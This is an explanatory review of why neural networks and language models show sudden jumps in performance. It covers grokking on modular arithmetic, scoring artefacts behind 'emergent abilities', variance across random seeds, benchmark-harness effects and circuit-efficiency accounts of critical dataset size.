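# Sudden gains in model knowledge as training data grows, and how far they have been explained

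## What a sudden gain is, and what "more data" can mean

Neural networks sometimes go from failing a task to mastering it within a short stretch of training, or after a small change in the data. In the best-known case, grokking, a network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then begins to get them right. Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term in *Grokking* (2022), having found the effect partly by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI wanted to know how many sums a model must be trained on before it can add any two numbers, and they left some of their runs going for days instead of hours.

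The problems used modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again after a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 11 + 2 = 1. Power and colleagues mostly used a clock of 97 numbers, and their main experiment used division, the reverse of multiplication. Modulo 97, 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one more than 97 and so counts as 1.

Leaving out division by zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such equations. The network trained on a random half of them (the training set) and was tested on the other half (the test set). Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The task was to fill in the blanks of a table from the entries already there, like a sudoku.

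The network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about 400,000 adjustable numbers, called weights, not counting those in its symbol tables. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, here, single symbols. For each token, its attention layers compute how much information to draw from every earlier token, which lets the network combine both numbers of an equation at the equals sign. At each training step, the network processes a batch of equations, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more probable.

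Accuracy and loss both measure the network's progress. Accuracy is the share of equations for which the network gives the right answer the highest probability. Loss is the average of −ln *p* over the equations, where *p* is the probability the network gives the right answer. A network that gives 97 possible answers equal probability has a loss of about 4.6 and an accuracy of about 1%. Any change in *p* affects the loss, but accuracy changes only when a right answer becomes, or stops being, the most probable one.

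Accuracy on the training set came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalization, meaning correct answers on examples outside the training set, until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to reach near-perfect accuracy on the test set. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, which means that the network gave the right answers less and less probability during that period.

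Power and colleagues set up that run to show how late generalization can begin, and they left out weight decay, a training penalty that pushes the weights toward zero. Most of their other experiments used weight decay, which more than halved the number of examples needed for generalization compared with most of the alternatives they tried. The long delay was also typical only when the training set was close to the smallest size at which the model generalized within the allotted steps. With more of the table in the training set, training and test accuracy rose much more closely together.

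The effect of a smaller training set is clearest in a different task from the same paper, combining permutations of five objects, which gives a table of 14,400 entries. When the training share was between 25% and 30%, each percentage point less raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. Compounded over those five points, that makes the median time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, shrank. Final accuracy stayed at 100% within this range, so less data only made the model take longer to reach it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) later found the same ordering in modular arithmetic, reporting grokking with 33%, 31% and 30% of the data and longer waits at the two smaller shares.

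### Sentences, facts and rules

Researchers usually describe the network before the jump as having memorized, meaning that it fits particular training examples without a rule that carries over to new ones. For modular division, that would be a lookup table of 4,656 answers. After the jump, the network must contain something better, and researchers look for a circuit, which is a set of weights and activations (the numbers that flow through the network as it runs) that together carry out an identifiable computation.

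Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, repeated the experiment with addition modulo 97, using 20% of the 9,409 sums for training. In their main run, test accuracy stayed at about 20% before it jumped. They describe this as near chance, but chance is about 1%. The 20% more likely comes from the design of their network, which adds the codes of the two numbers at the start, so that 5 + 40 and 40 + 5 become the same input. About a fifth of the test sums appear in the training set with the numbers swapped, so the network could get those right by memorization alone.

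For facts about the world, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from knowing that Paris is France's capital, whatever the wording. To test for knowledge, they generated biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. For each person, they set aside some sentence patterns and tested the model only on those, so memorizing the training sentences word for word would not help. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn a fact without being able to reproduce any training document that contains it.

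No rule yields an invented person's birthplace, though. Zucchet and colleagues built their facts so that none follows from any other. A model can carry a fact over to a new wording, but it cannot work out the birthplace of someone who never appeared in its training data. A sudden rise in factual recall therefore differs from grokking, even where the curves look alike, because the model has stored more facts rather than learned a rule that makes storing them unnecessary. Many authors obscure this difference by using "memorize" for both. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, count a fact as memorized when the model completes a template sentence with exactly the right value, which is a looser test than one that uses wordings absent from training.

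### Four quantities under one name

"More data" can mean more distinct examples, more tokens processed in a run, more exposures (the number of times a given fact appears in training), or a higher mixing ratio (the share of all training tokens that comes from one chosen dataset). These are easy to confuse because in some settings they increase together. When a model reads fresh text once, the number of distinct tokens equals the number of tokens processed, and the classical scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and its training tokens, need only one term for data. When a model passes over the same text several times, the tokens processed equal the distinct tokens multiplied by the number of passes. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the classical laws do not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones.

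How much a repeat helps depends on how many came before it. Summarizing earlier work on language models, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that a few passes over a corpus lower the loss nearly as much as the same amount of new text, but that the benefit of further passes then falls sharply. Grokking involves far more repetition than that. At the usual batch size of Power and colleagues, 512 equations per step, a million steps would show the network each training equation about 110,000 times, so the data was limited only in the number of distinct equations.

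The number of exposures to a fact also differs from the number of passes over the data. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) notes that a single pass over a large web crawl might present the capital of the United States a million times. The same pass might present an obscure birthday once. In one of the paper's datasets, a language model had written each biography in 40 versions, so 25 passes gave 1,000 exposures to each fact. The paper's models stored about two bits of information per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit after 100.

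Where a set of facts makes up part of a larger training mix, and training samples the facts evenly, the four quantities obey a simple relation:

exposures per fact = (mixing ratio × tokens processed) ÷ (number of facts × tokens per fact)

A set of 1,000 facts, each 100 tokens long, contains 100,000 tokens. If the set makes up 1% of a billion-token training run, it fills 10 million tokens, so each fact appears 100 times.

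| Change | Distinct facts | Tokens processed | Mixing ratio | Exposures per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1% | 100 |
| Twice the facts | 2,000 | 1 billion | 1% | 50 |
| Twice the run | 1,000 | 2 billion | 1% | 200 |
| Twice the ratio | 1,000 | 1 billion | 2% | 200 |
| Twice the facts and the run | 2,000 | 2 billion | 1% | 100 |

Every row below the first could be described as "twice the data", but the number of exposures halves in one row, doubles in two and stays the same in another. Differences this large can determine whether a model learns a fact at all. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall passed the study's various thresholds between about 10 and 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a steep rise at higher counts, up to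 about 300 exposures, and a leveling-off near 1,000. The two studies used different models and tests, so no single number of exposures marks the point at which a model learns a fact.

Experiments by Gu and colleagues show that the other quantities matter beyond setting the number of exposures. Their typical setting matches the worked example. In a run of 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies at a ratio of 0.1, the model sees each biography about 100 times, which implies roughly 100 tokens per biography. But when they raised the ratio to 0.2 and extended the training of a model with 70 million weights to 512 billion tokens, the model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The rest of the mix evidently matters too, so a report of a jump "with more data" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which quantity grew and which stayed fixed.

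### What a jump leaves open

An abrupt transition is a large change in performance over a narrow range of some variable. This definition describes only the shape of a curve. It leaves four questions open, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

Accuracy can jump even when a model improves steadily, because an answer counts as correct only once it crosses a cutoff. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such metrics can create apparent jumps and recommends reporting continuous quantities, such as loss, alongside accuracy. In the division experiment, the test loss also turned around late, so accuracy alone did not create the delay. But this is weak evidence about whether the change inside the network was as sudden as the curve.

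Even if the change is real, researchers can't tell from a perfect test score what the network now computes, because more than one method can produce that score. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) describes networks that solve the same modular sums with different algorithms, and many others whose workings researchers had not been able to decipher. To find out which method a network uses, researchers have to examine its internal computations.

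Identifying the finished circuit does not explain how training produced it or why that took so long. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argues that earlier research showed what grokking looks like and which structures exist once it is over, but left the delay unexplained. This is a little unfair, because earlier studies had already found progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that improve smoothly before the test score jumps, as Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. But these measures only track gradual progress and don't explain what drives it or sets its pace. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) study a model simple enough to solve by hand, in which fitting the training data, learning the useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are three separate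 events. They find that similar learning curves can hide different reasons for the gaps between these events.

The last question is why the threshold fell at a particular step, number of examples or mixing ratio, and not at half or twice that value. The answer may not involve the circuit. Truong and colleagues suggest that the formation of circuits determines what a network learns, while the overall size of its weights determines when it generalizes. They concede that their evidence for the link is a coincidence in timing. Manir and Rupa found that their networks grokked only within a narrow range of weight decay, so a setting unrelated to the data can determine whether a jump happens.

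Some thresholds may depend on how long the experimenter trains the network. Suppose each percentage point of data removed from the training set increases the training time needed to generalize by 40 to 50%. A researcher who stops every run at 100,000 steps will then see a sharp boundary between the training shares at which the network generalizes and those at which it does not. Training for ten times as many steps would lower that boundary by about six points, if the trend held. A critical dataset size is the size at which a fully trained network changes from memorizing to generalizing, so extra training must not move it.

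## Whether the jump lies in the model, the score or the single run

The best-known claims about sudden gains in large language models concern model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper listed dozens of examples. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation grew by several powers of ten, until the version with 13 billion weights did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including mathematics, history and law, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion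 did much better. Wei and colleagues thought this could mean that a model must exceed a certain size to answer knowledge questions across many subjects.

Wei and colleagues did not plot performance against dataset size, because many model families train models of every size on the same number of examples. But the dispute that followed was mostly about how performance is scored, which matters just as much when the horizontal axis shows training steps or data.

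### How a score can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Take exact match, a rule under which an answer counts only if every token in it is right. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and suppose that errors on different tokens are independent. It then gets all *k* tokens of an answer right with probability *p*ᵏ. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

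| Probability of getting one token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers with all ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.60 to 0.80 removes two errors per answer but raises the exact-match score by only ten points, while going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes one and a half errors and raises it by 49 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would conclude that the model learned almost nothing at first and then a great deal.

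Exact match can make steady progress look late and fairly steep, but it can't turn a tiny improvement in loss into a large jump in score. Since the loss per token is −ln *p*, the exact-match score for a *k*-token answer equals e raised to the power −*k* × loss. For the score to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss has to fall about 22-fold, however long the answer is.

Schaeffer and colleagues add two further causes, small tests and gaps in size between models. A model whose true accuracy is 0.6% will score zero on slightly more than half of all 100-question tests, so it often looks unable to do the task. They could also query only four GPT-3 models, and the two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. With no model between those sizes, even a gradual rise in accuracy looks like a sudden jump.

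Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact match, the GPT-3 family showed the familiar jump on the longer answers. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, and the improvement was smooth. When they kept exact match but generated many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance.

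They also looked at BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had identified emergent abilities. Over 92% of these cases appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a rule that gives a multiple-choice answer 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many BIG-Bench results used those two rules to begin with. A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's score jumped, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option. If that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score only falls from 0.26 to 0.24.

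Finally, they created jumps on purpose. The average error of small networks that compress and reconstruct images fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when an image counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff. Some theories of grokking similarly explain its late jump by treating accuracy as a threshold on the test loss.

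The papers by Wei and colleagues and by Schaeffer and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of the scoring explanation. They measured the loss on six of their BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose accuracy was close to chance. They called the explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that errors could spoil. The LaMDA result addresses part of that objection. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported emergent abilities come from the analysis, but that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities.

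The remaining question is partly one of definition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail score, such as exact match, but gradually under a finer one. Exact match is a sensible score for anyone who needs a correct sum, but a poor guide to how the model came to produce it.

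A continuous score does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted models' results on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, against their loss on general text over the course of training. Accuracy began to rise only once that loss fell below a certain value. The probability of the right answer and the Brier score, both continuous, also turned at a threshold. This is good evidence that the jump on these exams is not purely an effect of scoring. But all three measures depend on how the exam poses its questions, so they cannot show that the models suddenly gained knowledge.

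### Two clusters of runs

Another weakness of most of these curves is that each point comes from a single trained model. A random seed fixes a run's initial weights and the order of its data, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can end up with different abilities.

To measure this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times over. They used 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting from one number to another. The test was whether a network could handle longer problems than it had trained on. The addition networks trained on lengths up to 35 and faced length 40 in the test, and the counting networks trained up to length 30 and faced length 60. (Addition networks wrote their answers backwards, with markers for the digit positions, because earlier work had found that this makes longer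 sums learnable.)

At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters. Runs in one cluster solved most of the longer problems and runs in the other failed at nearly all of them, although every run at a given size had the same design and training settings. A researcher who trained one network per size would therefore see a jump whenever one run landed in the failing cluster and the run at the next size landed in the successful one. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues picked one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. The same seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each of these curves is a series of independent draws.

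Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success rises from 30% at one network size to 70% at the next. The average score then rises from about 31% to about 65%, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher with one run at each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, a 42% chance of seeing no change, and a 9% chance of seeing the larger network do worse.

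The addition results resembled this example. As the networks got wider or deeper, the most common score jumped at one size. But the share of runs that got more than 20% of the longer sums right and the average score of those runs both mostly rose gradually. The same reasoning can explain why larger models sometimes do worse. In the counting task, making the networks wider first lowered the average score and then raised it. The average among successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came from runs becoming less likely to succeed.

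Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had produced the clusters. For each addition problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged these values over the test set. This measure has no cutoff, and it reflects a run's errors even if they affect only one digit in forty. The two clusters remained, though they were less distinct in the counting task, where the failed runs formed a broad bump instead of a narrow peak. This is strong evidence that many of the networks really differed in ability. The scoring argument of Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't explain this result, because it assumes that the loss changes smoothly.

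Some changes with size were abrupt. Among the addition networks, successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied the depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the width. (A head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer.) No one-layer counting network could handle length 60, however wide it was, even though nearly all its answers at length 30 were right. These look like real limits on what a network of that shape can learn. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar limit on a retrieval task, which a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument, which it is if the argument claims that no ability ever depends on size. But in the addition experiments the limit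 lay well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a jump in a single curve is a poor way to locate it.

Another of their experiments varied the data instead of the network. Small transformers learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit every question in the training data. The networks also had to copy some sentences unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues varied only the share of these that had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does. Such sentences make the correct rule easier to learn.

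With 80 seeds for each mix, the average test score jumped from near zero to about 80% when these sentences reached 10% of the copying examples. Individual runs scored either zero, having learned the simpler rule, or between 80% and 100%. Some runs learned the simpler rule even when the share was 100%. So runs on the same data could learn different rules, and the mix affected only how likely a run was to learn each one.

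The sharp rise in the average fits poorly with the idea that jumps come from gradual changes in probability. If runs score close to either zero or 100%, a rise in the average from near zero to 80% means that the chance of learning the correct rule also rose steeply. Repeated runs can show that a jump in one curve was partly luck. Here they show that the chance of learning the rule changed over a narrow range, and why it changed at that mix still needs an explanation.

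### When the format changes and the knowledge does not

Zhao and colleagues then turned to a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights. Pretraining a model like this 80 times would have cost too much, so they took the finished model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and resumed training. (The output layer turns the model's internal activations into a probability for each possible next token.) They trained all the weights, not just the new ones, on two passes through a mix of news articles and MMLU training questions. For each mixing ratio, they repeated this with 80 different random replacements.

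The MMLU test has four options per question, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. The outcome depended on the share of MMLU questions in the training mix:

| MMLU share of the mix | Test accuracy across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or above in every run |

The models in the lower cluster scored near zero because they failed to produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions. If they had only been ignorant of history or law, guessing would still have given them about 25%. The models in the upper cluster had learned to respond in the required format. A model that answered "C" to every question would also be in the upper cluster, so only the part of a score above 25% reflected knowledge.

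So most of the gap between the clusters came from the answer format. A score meant to measure knowledge jumped by 25 points without a matching gain in knowledge. The original Qwen model already knew much of the material, and the added training was too limited to restore its full MMLU score.

The clusters also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test at the 10% mix rejected a single cluster (*p* < 0.001). In the 5% mix, the loss formed clusters even though every model's accuracy was close to zero, so accuracy can hide a division between runs as well as exaggerate one. But a continuous score such as the loss does not separate format from knowledge either. Suppose one model spreads all its probability evenly over the four answer letters, while another spreads only 1% evenly over them and gives the rest to other words. Neither favors the right option, yet their losses on the answer letter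 are about 1.4 and 6.0.

The loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 runs, so the split probably didn't come from some runs training badly. Model size also mattered. With 10% MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is about three times as large, always scored around or above the guessing level. Its scores formed two clusters at much lower shares of MMLU questions. The evidence for the larger model is thinner, as the paper's main text gives 80 runs per mix but its appendix mentions only 20, because of limited computing power.

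This experiment shows that a jump on a knowledge test can have little to do with knowledge. It does not prove that the jumps Wei and colleagues reported on MMLU were due to format, because their smaller models scored near 25%, not near zero. Format may also matter when recall of facts jumps with the mixing ratio, because a model may have stored a fact but be unable to produce it in the form the test requires.

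A model's score can also change with the test setup while its weights stay the same. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

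The two harnesses' best scores came from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the Standard harness gave 62.7% and the other gave 98.6%. At the low setting, they gave 17.5% and 98.0%. Reasoning effort therefore had a large effect under the Standard harness and almost none under the other.

Mixing the two harnesses makes progress look more abrupt than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discusses a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's score of 99.9% and an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was tested with the Standard harness, under which Astra scored 62.7%. Comparing the two models on that harness reduces the gain from 92 points to 55, which is still very large. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses, clearly labelled.

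### Repeating the whole of pretraining

Replacing the last layers of a finished model is a weaker test than repeating its pretraining. The remaining layers keep everything they learned in the original run, so all 80 Qwen runs share any chance effects from it. These runs show how much chance affects a model that has to relearn how to use its abilities. Measuring how much chance affects a model when it first acquires them requires training whole models from scratch several times.

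van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did this for small language models. They extended Pythia, a public set of models with saved checkpoints (copies of the weights taken during training), until there were ten full runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run processed about 300 billion tokens. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the way the text was shuffled and packed into batches.

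The results appear to vary much less than those of Zhao and colleagues. On the common benchmarks where the models beat chance, accuracy was generally similar across models of the same size trained with different seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both models had 410 million weights, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Their low scores therefore probably have a different cause, unstable training, which can hurt a model across many tasks. Statistics of their weights began to diverge from those of the other runs long before their scores got worse.

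Runs may still form clusters on particular abilities. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged a run as unusual if its final score was more than two standard deviations from the average. If half the runs had succeeded and half had failed, every run would have been about one standard deviation away, and this check would have missed the split. The plotted scores are close enough together that such a split is unlikely on the benchmarks as a whole. But on several of the harder benchmarks, models of every size scored at chance, so we can't tell from those scores whether some runs had learned more than others.

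Benchmark averages can also hide large differences between runs. If each run had an independent 50% chance of learning each answer on a 1,000-question test, nearly every run would score between 47% and 53%, yet any two would disagree on about half the questions. In *PolyPythias*, runs with similar scores often gave different answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

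Among larger models, scores varied little between runs in one experiment and strongly in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a model with 3 billion weights, and suggests that large training batches helped to keep the results stable. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that the benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, varied strongly across eight seeds. Much of that variation remained when the runs shared the same data order and differed only in their initial weights. Scores on one benchmark, HellaSwag, stayed fairly stable, so the amount of variation depends on the test as well as the model. Neither experiment has nearly enough runs to show whether the scores form two clusters.

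Full pretraining runs do differ abruptly when researchers look at a single ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten Pythia runs at each of the same five sizes. In one task, the prompt repeated a string but stopped before its last token, which the model had to supply. They counted a run as successful if the model gave that token the highest probability at the end of training. Some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten did at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million. The successful runs learned the task at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. This supports the findings of Zhao and colleagues without any replacement of layers. However, ten successes out of ten don't prove that every run at those sizes would succeed, because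 a true success rate of 75% would produce that result about 6% of the time.

The answer in this task is a single token, so the jump cannot come from errors adding up over a long answer. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked a continuous measure, the probability of the right token, which stayed very small and then leaped from one checkpoint to the next. But a plot of probability can hide early progress. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand halves the loss, from 13.8 to 6.9, but would be invisible on a scale from 0 to 1. After the first thousand training steps, the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous may have taken up to two billion tokens of training.

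## Experiments that change the number of training examples

If the number of training examples determines whether a network memorizes or generalizes, changing that number alone should change the outcome. Power and colleagues found that smaller training sets delay generalization. Later researchers asked whether there is a size below which networks never generalize and, if so, why.

### A minimum number of examples

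Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, define the critical dataset size as the smallest number of examples, *n*, at which a model's average test accuracy reaches a chosen level, ε:

critical size = smallest *n* for which average test accuracy after training on *n* examples ≥ ε

The average is over random draws of *n* examples, and ε is the accuracy at which the model levels off once it has enough data. Zhu and colleagues expect three regimes. When the training set is well below the critical size, the network memorizes its examples and never generalizes. Near the critical size, it memorizes first and generalizes later, which is called grokking. Well above it, training and test accuracy rise together, and more examples only speed up learning.

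They call this hypothesis informal because applying it requires knowing ε in advance and because they set no exact boundaries between the regimes. The formula also leaves out the length of training, which can move such a threshold.

The researchers first tested addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums. They set aside a quarter of the sums for testing and trained a one-layer transformer on random samples of the rest. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, the network fit its training set but got fewer than half of the test sums right. With 2,000 examples, about 16% of all possible sums, it fit the training set within 500 steps and reached 100% test accuracy at around step 3,500. As the training set grew further, the time to generalize fell from about 3,500 steps to about 500, while the time to memorize barely changed.

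Only the number of examples differed between these runs, so the extra examples must have made the models generalize earlier. It is less clear that 1,500 examples are too few, because the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

Researchers disagree about how fast the delay shrinks. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) fits a power law in which the time to generalize is roughly inversely proportional to the square of a term the paper calls data complexity, so doubling that term would cut the time to about a quarter. But a power law has no threshold, since it gives a finite time for any amount of data. As the training set shrinks toward the critical size, the time seems to rise much more steeply than this power law predicts, so the law can hold only for larger training sets.

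More data may not always help. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) examines whether generalization keeps getting faster as a dataset grows past the critical size. It cites experiments by Wen and colleagues on parity, the task of deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. In some, networks generalized from smaller datasets but failed to learn from a larger one in the time allowed.

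### Film reviews and restaurant reviews

Zhu and colleagues then trained networks on real text to classify reviews as positive or negative, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They used about 21,000 training reviews from the film site IMDB or 352,000 from Yelp, where customers rate businesses.

To get a delay on these tasks, they had to create one. They multiplied the network's initial weights by ten and used a weight decay of 0.01, a hundredth of the value in the addition runs. A network with such large weights fits its training set quickly, and weight decay then takes a long time to shrink them. Their estimate of the wait is

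time to generalize ≈ ln(*w*₀ / *w*\*) ÷ γ

where *w*₀ is the initial size of the weights, *w*\* is the size at which the network generalizes, and γ is the rate of decay. On IMDB, test accuracy stayed near 50% until about step 350,000, long after the network had fit the training reviews, and then jumped to about 87%. The jump shows that grokking is possible on text, but not that networks with ordinary settings learn text this way.

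Accuracy changed much more smoothly with dataset size than it did on the addition task. On IMDB, it rose from about 67% with a small share of the reviews to about 80% as the share grew. On Yelp, removing 90% of the reviews lowered accuracy by only about five points. When accuracy rises this gradually, the critical size depends heavily on the choice of ε. Setting ε at 70% gives a much smaller critical size than setting it at 79%, and neither size marks a visible change in the network's behavior.

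The text runs also changed more than one quantity. In the addition runs, each step used every training example once, regardless of the dataset's size. In the text runs, each step used 128 reviews, so with a larger dataset, each review had been used fewer times by any given step.

In another experiment on IMDB, Zhu and colleagues found that wider and deeper networks needed more reviews to reach the same accuracy. With ordinary language models, by contrast, larger models usually get a lower loss from the same data. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their unusual settings explain the difference. The critical dataset size depends on the network and its settings as well as on the data.

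### Why memorizing becomes the more expensive solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) had proposed an explanation for the threshold a year earlier, in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Their explanation starts with how a network expresses confidence. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and every wrong one has a logit of 0. If the right answer has a logit of 5, its probability is 57%. With a logit of 10, its probability is 99.5%.

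So even a network that gets every training example right can lower its loss by making all of its logits larger. That usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The quantity that training minimizes is

total loss = average of −ln *p* + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

where *p* is the probability of the right answer, α is the strength of weight decay, and the weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Training settles where a further gain in confidence would no longer be worth the larger penalty.

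Suppose a network can fit its training set either with circuits that memorize the examples or with circuits that compute the answers by a general rule. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. If the generalizing circuits are more efficient, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening them and weakening the memorizing ones, even though its training accuracy is already perfect. This raises test accuracy.

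The number of training examples determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorizing circuit has to store something for nearly every new example, so the weight norm it needs for a given logit grows with the dataset. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer to a new example and needs no change. If each stored answer added one unit of penalty and the general rule added 1,500 units in total, memorizing would have the smaller penalty below 1,500 examples and the rule would have it above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. Zhu and colleagues use the same name for a threshold in test accuracy, which need not fall at the same number of examples.

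Efficiency explains why the network ends up generalizing, but the delay also requires the memorizing circuit to form faster. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation of two ready-made lookup tables. Both gave right answers on the training set, but only one did on the test set. Training could change only the strengths of the two tables. The simulation produced a grokking curve when the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. The delay disappeared when both tables strengthened equally fast, and the test loss never fell when the generalizing table was the less efficient one. This shows that the proposed ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but not that they cause it in a real network, where circuits have to form from scratch.

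### Taking examples away

The account makes predictions that researchers can check in real networks, and Varma and colleagues tested four of them on addition modulo 113.

The first experiment measured the weight norm that memorizing and generalizing networks need to produce a given logit. For memorizing, the researchers trained networks on sums with random answers, which no rule can predict. For generalizing, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the known general method for modular addition. As predicted, the norm needed rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. However, the results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than some generalizing ones. Random answers may also overstate the norm needed to memorize real sums, because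 a network can store 5 + 40 and 40 + 5 as a single entry when they have the same answer, but not when their answers are unrelated.

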